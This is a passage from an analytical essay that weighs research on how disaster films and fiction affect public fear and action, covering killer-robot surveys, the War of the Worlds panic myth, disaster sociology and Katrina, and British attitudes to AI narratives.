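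*Don't Look Up* ends with a failed rescue, but comparing it with *The Day After Tomorrow* can't isolate the effect of that ending on viewers, because *Don't Look Up* was also a comedy, had famous actors and mocked recognisable kinds of politician.

### Reminders of killer robots

The closest evidence for AI concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding to. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting fears that come from films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether films contribute to these fears in a survey experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, published in 2018. They summarise it in an article on the website Good Authority.

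Survey respondents said which hit films and television series they had seen from a list that included some with killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that they already had films in mind, and half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". Neither answering the film questions first nor seeing the phrase had a significant effect on opinion in the sample as a whole.

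People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others. Reminding people of science fiction increased opposition further, but only among the most devoted fans. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong but do not give its size in the article.

Fans may oppose the weapons more because of the films, or because people who watch many such films already distrust powerful machines. The finding about the reminder is better evidence because respondents were randomly assigned to receive it first. But if the sample included 100 devoted fans, only about 50 would have been in each half. With groups that small, the margin of error for the difference between them on a yes-or-no question is about 20 percentage points. For the whole sample it is about six points, so the study could easily have missed an effect of three or four points on the general public.

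An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the name "killer robots" made no difference to public support for a campaign to ban the weapons. She concluded that the machines themselves frighten people, although the name did seem to affect how the press covered the campaign. In Young and Carpenter's research, few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words.

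Researchers reminded half the people in an experiment of films about evil machines, and inferred from the results that such films may have little effect on most people's opinions. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that reminding people of such films has little effect. *The Terminator* and its imitators had been popular for decades, so many of the people who weren't reminded had probably seen such films too. If those films had made the whole country more afraid of robots, both halves of the sample would have been equally afraid, and the results would have been the same.

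The AI films and documentaries of 2025 and 2026 still seem to lack a study even as good as the one in Norwich. National polls are unlikely to fill the gap, because few respondents will have seen any one documentary. Researchers could instead offer free tickets to a random half of a large group and question everyone a month later, including those who never used their ticket.

### Who acts in the story

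Researchers on climate communication became interested in stories partly because explaining the facts had worked less well than they hoped. *More than scientists*, a study of how messages and the people who deliver them affect viewers, says that facts and scientific evidence have mostly failed to increase public concern. Stories also have characters, and one theory is that viewers are more likely to take action if they see people like themselves doing so on screen.

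In *The Day After*, ordinary people are victims throughout, and Schofield and Pavelchak found that viewers' faith in their own political actions fell. Lowe and colleagues describe *The Day After Tomorrow* as casting scientists as heroes, politicians as villains and the public as victims. Most of the Norwich viewers still did not see saving the world as a job for experts, since 67% said that everybody was responsible for climate change and 24% named governments and world leaders. But they struggled to think of anything useful to do. One focus group member said that the solution had to be political because "individuals can't do very much".

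Experiments that randomly assign people to stories give better evidence. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* reports a British experiment in which short films about people deliberately taking climate action in the present increased donations to environmental causes. This is one of the few results that measure donations instead of intentions. However, written fiction did no better than scientific information. If the written stories had similar characters, a story about ordinary people taking action was not enough by itself, and the films' pictures or performances must have mattered too.

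A story about people who fight back can also encourage actions its makers may not want. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, which is set in oppressive or ruined societies. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it. The second result contrasts with the loss of confidence after *The Day After*, perhaps because many dystopias show rebels winning, which no one in *The Day After* can do.

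In *Joy*, McCormick, Aldous and Yarbrough compared three kinds of hero and waited longer before measuring the effect. They randomly assigned 352 Americans to watch a clip about a Kenyan farmer adapting to climate change, a British government responding to deadly smog, or a community resisting a gas company. Four weeks later, participants reported which of 12 actions they had taken in the previous two weeks, such as talking to a friend about the environment or contacting an official. People who had felt more joy while watching reported more actions, after adjusting for their earlier actions. So did people who had felt more fear, though the link was weaker.

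These results don't show that joy causes action. McCormick and colleagues assigned the clips at random, but not the emotions. People who are keen to act may also get more pleasure from watching others do so. Every participant saw one of the three clips, so the study can't show whether any clip was better than none. It also left out people who denied that the climate was changing or that humans were responsible. Four weeks is still a long follow-up for this kind of research. McCormick and colleagues note that very few studies follow viewers beyond the first questionnaire, and that in those few, the early effects did not persist.

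## Panicking crowds and rescue plots compared with the evidence

Disaster films can give a false picture of how people behave even if they change few viewers' opinions. That picture does the most harm when an official believes it while deciding whether to issue a warning. This section compares two parts of the usual story, the panicking crowd and the rescue that follows, with the evidence.

### The steps of the rescue plot

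The American critic Susan Sontag divided the typical science-fiction film of the 1950s and early 1960s into five phases in her essay *The Imagination of Disaster* (1965, reprinted in Rose's anthology *Science Fiction*). *Armageddon* (1998), in which an asteroid heads for Earth, follows most of them.

| Phase | Sontag's outline | *Armageddon* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, usually a young scientist, sees the threat, and nobody believes him | Meteors hit New York, and an amateur astronomer spots the asteroid |
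| 2 | Many witnesses see a great act of destruction | NASA calculates that the asteroid will strike in 18 days |
| 3 | Scientists and generals confer, and countries drop their quarrels | NASA trains a team of oil drillers, who refuel at a Russian space station |
| 4 | Counter-attacks fail, cities fall and crowds stampede | Fragments hit Shanghai and Paris, and one of the two shuttles crashes |
| 5 | A last weapon, often an untested nuclear one, works | The chief driller sets off a nuclear bomb by hand, and the asteroid splits and misses |

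*Armageddon* shows little disbelief, since NASA accepts the danger almost at once. Officials keep the asteroid secret because they expect riots and religious hysteria if the public finds out.

Both versions of the rescue plot depend on five assumptions:

- There is one clear threat.
- At some moment, doubt about it ends.
- People then unite.
- A few heroes take the decisive action.
- They succeed in time.

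Sontag considered the films unrealistic. She called the scenes of international cooperation a "UN fantasy" and found a great deal of wishful thinking in them. According to a 2013 Slate article on 1950s monster films, she thought science fiction offered an escape into danger with "last-minute happy endings" and also made unbearable fears feel normal. She described the films' images of disaster as "the emblem of an inadequate response" to the threat of nuclear war. Her claims about audiences are interpretations based on the films alone.

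She also called a scene of panicked crowds on a highway or bridge "obligatory". But she thought real people living under the nuclear threat were more like the Berliners of 1945, who reportedly stayed fairly calm when they heard that Hitler had decided to kill them all.

### The War of the Worlds broadcast

The best-known example of mass panic is the reaction to Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which the American network CBS broadcast on 30 October 1938. In the play, news bulletins describe a Martian invasion. The *New York Times* ran the headline "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact".

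Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton University, published the standard study, *The Invasion from Mars*, in 1940. BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* gives his estimates that six million people heard the play and perhaps 1.2 million of them were "frightened" or "disturbed", which is not the same as panicking. On those figures, four in five listeners were not upset, and those who were made up less than 1% of a population of about 130 million.

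The audience may have been smaller still. Snopes reports that the ratings company C.E. Hooper found only 2% of its national respondents tuned in to Welles. Two per cent of the population would be about 2.6 million people, less than half Cantril's figure, although Hooper's interviewers worked by telephone and so missed homes without one. That night, reporters at the *Long Island Daily Press* telephoned 50 people and found four listening, none of them upset. Four in 50 is 8%, which is closer to Cantril's estimate than to Hooper's, but 50 calls in one area are too few to choose between them. The poll therefore does not confirm Hooper's rating, although Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'* treats it as confirmation. It is more useful as a sign that the reporters could not easily find anyone in distress.

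Media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that newspapers created the story of the panic. They point out in Slate (2013) that wire services carried sensational reports about unnamed listeners, but no newspaper reported a verified suicide connected with the play. Media scholar W. Joseph Campbell adds in Big Think's *Halloween’s Media Myth* that papers dropped the story after a day or two. If thousands of people had fled, papers should have had injuries to report for weeks.

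The reason newspapers would have exaggerated is less certain. According to Poynter, Pooley and Socolow think the papers wanted to discredit radio, a new competitor. A. Brad Schwartz, who wrote a book on the broadcast, doubts this in The Daily Beast because newspaper circulation was rising along with radio's popularity. Editors may simply have liked the story.

Cantril's study could not show how common fear was. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) uses archives to reconstruct how the research came about. Cantril belonged to a radio research project that had finished little and would soon need its grant renewed. Its director, Paul Lazarsfeld, hoped that publications about the broadcast would help secure the renewal. His colleague Herta Herzog interviewed frightened listeners in depth to learn why they were frightened, but such interviews are a poor way to estimate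 how many people were. The project also had a broader survey, which Frank Stanton of CBS had started the morning after the broadcast. Schwartz accuses Cantril of deliberately including too many frightened people and ignoring survey answers from listeners who knew the play was fiction.

Stanton later recalled that most people had not heard the play and that those who had took it as a prank. He was not neutral, since he had expected people to blame CBS for alarming the country. Schwartz told Michigan Public (2015) that "the hysteria existed but it was smaller than people tend to think", and this view seems to fit the evidence best.

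Herzog found in interviews that some listeners had been "checking up", or comparing the broadcast with other evidence. That finding has held up better than the claim of panic, and researchers later found the same behavior, known as milling, in Hawaii.

### What people do in disasters

American agencies began funding disaster research in the late 1940s to find out whether the public would panic after a nuclear attack. According to *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006), field researchers had learned by the 1960s that panic was not a problem, that residents did much of the searching and rescuing themselves, and that there was less crime and disorder than in normal times. In *Images of Disaster Behavior* (1971), the sociologists Quarantelli and Dynes were already writing about disaster myths and their consequences. Disaster myths are widely held beliefs that this research contradicts.

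Two terrorist attacks provided harder tests, because the victims were crowded together and had little idea what was happening. At the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, more than 99% of the people below the floors the aircraft hit got out, according to federal investigators, which seems unlikely if people had been fighting one another on the stairs. Many had first stopped to collect belongings or ask what was going on. After the London bombings of 7 July 2005, the psychologist John Drury and colleagues collected accounts from survivors, who described far more help between strangers than selfishness. Survivors may have kept quiet about their own selfish behaviour, but they had less reason to hide other people's.

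When people outside the official danger zone also leave, researchers call it an "evacuation shadow", which they first documented at Three Mile Island. Tierney and colleagues attribute this behaviour to caution, or to confusion about the warning or distrust of it, though officials may mistake it for panic.

Disaster films have helped keep the myth of panic alive, though how much is unclear. The disaster scholar David Etkin complains in YFile about a familiar Hollywood line, "You can't tell them the truth. It will cause mass panic." Quarantelli (1980), in *The Study Of Disaster Movies*, described a pilot study of such films and the difficulties of doing one. Tierney and colleagues cite his later work, along with research by Mitchell and colleagues, as evidence that the films both reflect and spread mistaken beliefs. Mitchell and colleagues looked for five common myths in 11 films and concluded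 that the message was often mixed and inconsistent, so some films evidently show people behaving sensibly. Counting the myths in films cannot show that viewers learned them there, because screenwriters may be repeating what people already believe.

### Officials who expect panic

Officials who expect panic can make a disaster worse by withholding warnings that people need or by treating victims as a threat. At Three Mile Island, fear of panic was one reason the state left its potassium iodide in a warehouse. In 2005 even the American Red Cross promoted household preparedness with the slogan that a person can't stop a tornado or an attack but "can stop panic". Tierney and colleagues objected that households can reduce the damage from disasters, and that the slogan made panic sound inevitable.

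Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005, is their main example of the second kind of harm. They examined two weeks of coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the New Orleans *Times-Picayune*. Early reports described looters running wild, and later ones compared the city to a war zone. News organisations also repeated rumours, which later proved groundless, of child rape and multiple murders in the Superdome, a stadium where people had taken shelter. Captions on a widely circulated set of photographs described Black people as "looting" goods and white people doing the same thing as "finding" them.

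Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, at first put search and rescue ahead of everything else. Within three days of the storm, she and the mayor told police to pursue lawbreakers instead. People were still trapped in flooded houses, so Tierney and colleagues conclude that the decision directly affected who survived. Later, a thousand military police "stormed" the convention center, where people were waiting for buses, and searched hundreds of them for weapons, drugs and alcohol.

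Residents' own fear of looters can also put them in danger, because some ignore evacuation warnings and stay to guard their homes. The belief that disasters lead to looting is hard to disprove, because reporters often say that the National Guard has arrived to prevent it, and when no looting follows, the Guard gets the credit. But there would also have been no looting if nobody had intended to loot, just as the New Year after Y2K would have been quiet if the bug had posed no threat.

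Tierney and colleagues wrote only months after Katrina and called their analysis preliminary. They accepted that nobody yet had solid data on how much looting there had been. They chose quotations to illustrate an argument without counting how many articles fitted it, and they could not estimate how many people died because police stopped searching. Even so, the order to the police is strong evidence that officials acted on an unchecked belief about the crowd.

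Some news coverage is better. *Quick Response Report #117* found that reporting on Hurricane Georges was largely accurate, except that it tended to dwell on looting and overcharging.

### Crowds that do cause harm

Critics of the panic myth can also overstate their case. After Hurricane Hugo in 1989, there was large-scale looting on the Caribbean island of St. Croix, though not in other places the storm hit. Quarantelli investigated and blamed a combination of almost total destruction, a government that had stopped functioning, no word of when help would come, and bitter inequality and high crime from before the storm. Tierney and colleagues admit that New Orleans was similar in many of these respects. The general findings of disaster research therefore have known exceptions, which occur where people have good reason to think they are on their own.

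People in a very dense crowd can die without anyone behaving badly, because those at the back cannot see what is happening at the front and those in the middle cannot move. In 1989, a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield fatally injured 97 supporters. Police at first blamed the supporters, but in 2016 an inquest jury found that the supporters were not to blame. An official who blames such deaths on panic will try to calm the crowd, when a wider exit or fewer tickets would save more lives.

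Bank runs are a more serious exception. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank, in California, tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, and the bank failed. Each customer had a sensible reason to hurry, since those who waited might have had trouble getting their money, but together they caused the failure. A shop can run out of toilet paper in the same way if every customer buys one extra pack. This is not panic in the narrow sense, because the action helps the person who takes it, but announcing that a bank is in trouble could still cause a run. Officials therefore have more reason to fear causing a run than a stampede, although Americans who had been told for a year about possible computer failures did not start a run on the banks in 1999.

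Most research on panic concerns floods, storms, fires and attacks, in which people can help someone nearby. When the warning is that AI might cause extinction, there is nobody nearby to rescue. The calm that researchers found in disasters is therefore only indirect evidence about how people would respond if such a warning became urgent.

### The rescue plot and the earlier cases

The opening of the plot is fairly accurate. Robert Bemer, for example, warned about two-digit dates long before anyone listened. But screenwriters have little use for false warnings, so films rarely show one that people were right to doubt, such as the alert in Hawaii.

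People who agree that AI is dangerous could still oppose each other's remedies, because they may fear different threats. In Quinnipiac's September poll, some Americans worried more about people misusing AI and others about AI agents acting on their own. The first group might want tighter control of who can use AI, and the second might want developers to stop building agents.

Of the AI incidents so far, the Hugging Face break-in most closely resembles the scene in which witnesses confirm the hero's report. Doubt remained because people disagreed about what the break-in meant, and many seem not to have heard of it.

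The idea that disasters unite people has more basis in fact. Tierney and colleagues report that communities put aside old conflicts in the emergency period after a disaster. But COVID-19 lasted much longer and affected a whole country, and Democrats and Republicans moved further apart on how serious it was. Like Sontag's Martians, the virus threatened people regardless of which side they were on, so a shared threat was evidently not enough to keep them united.

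Ordinary people also do much more in disasters than rescue plots show. In Script Magazine's *Beyond Spectacle*, disaster expert Montano says that family and neighbours rescue more people than professional responders do. Many people also stayed at home in 2020 before anyone ordered them to.

Programmers finished many of the Y2K repairs in time, but rescue films leave out what follows such a success, when people argue about whether the work was needed. In *Armageddon*, everyone can see the asteroid split, whereas nobody could see the failures that the Y2K repairs prevented. If people averted an AI disaster, the result might be just as hard to see, and others could later cite it as a reason to ignore the next warning.

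### Which AI stories people recognise and fear

The plot also leaves out how powerless people feel. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) measured this in a British survey of 1,078 online panel members, with answers weighted to match the population. The 85% who had heard of AI read one-sentence versions of eight common stories about it, four hopeful and four frightening. They said which stories they had come across and rated each from 1 to 10 on two scales, from concerned to excited and from unlikely to likely. The table counts the three most concerned ratings and the three most likely ones.

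| Story | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| AI gives the military smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| People come to prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| AI medicine lets people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
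| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| People become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Familiarity does not explain which stories worried people. Only 20% had heard the story about preferring AI to human company, yet it caused as much concern as the best-known story on the list. Cave and colleagues accidentally mentioned relationships in both stories on the questionnaire, which may explain some of the similarity. Even two stories meant as hopes, about smarter weapons and the perfect friend, produced more concern than excitement.

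The story about powerful computers is the closest to a disaster film, and 44% knew it. But it ends where Sontag's first phase begins, and it does not mention anyone dying. None of the eight stories includes a warning, a response or a rescue, so the survey shows which dangers people had heard of, but not how they expected the stories to end.

Cave and colleagues found only limited signs of films in people's descriptions of AI. Of the 622 people who answered when asked to describe AI to a friend, 25% mentioned robots and 14 people, about 2%, mentioned fiction. All the works they named were films or television series, including *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*. The question was not about where people's ideas came from, so probably more than 2% had such stories in mind.

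Of the respondents, 61.8% disagreed that they could affect how AI develops. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" Others said that companies would go ahead regardless, or that it was too late to contain the technology. People felt this way regardless of which of the eight stories they had heard. This is some evidence that frightening stories are not to blame for the feeling of powerlessness, but it is limited because nearly everyone had heard at least one.

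### Whether a false story can still be useful

One defense of the rescue plot is that a story can do good without being accurate. People who think catastrophe is certain have no reason to act, and a film in which a plan works at least suggests that plans can work. The loss of faith in political action after *The Day After*, in which nobody comes to the rescue, gives this argument some support, as does the research on fear appeals and advice.

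This defence conflates the belief that somebody can avert the catastrophe with the belief that I can help. *Armageddon* supports only the first. Someone who leaves the cinema sure that experts will cope has less reason to write to a legislator than someone who is unsure. Sontag wrote of these films that "we are merely spectators; we watch", and the British respondents described their own position with AI in much the same way.

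Cave and colleagues suggest testing stories that let audiences imagine playing an active part in how AI develops. Such stories would need a different kind of hero. One respondent thought consumers might have some collective influence if they chose carefully which AI products to buy. This is a plausible way to put pressure on a company, but it would be difficult to make into a thriller.

The defence would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could show one group a short film in which a few experts stop an AI disaster, a second group a version in which thousands of ordinary people force a company to stop, and a third group an unrelated film. They would then ask everyone whether anyone can prevent such a disaster and whether they themselves can help, and count how many people write a letter in the following month. The defence would fail if the film about experts strengthened only the belief that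 someone can prevent a disaster and led to no more letters than the unrelated film.
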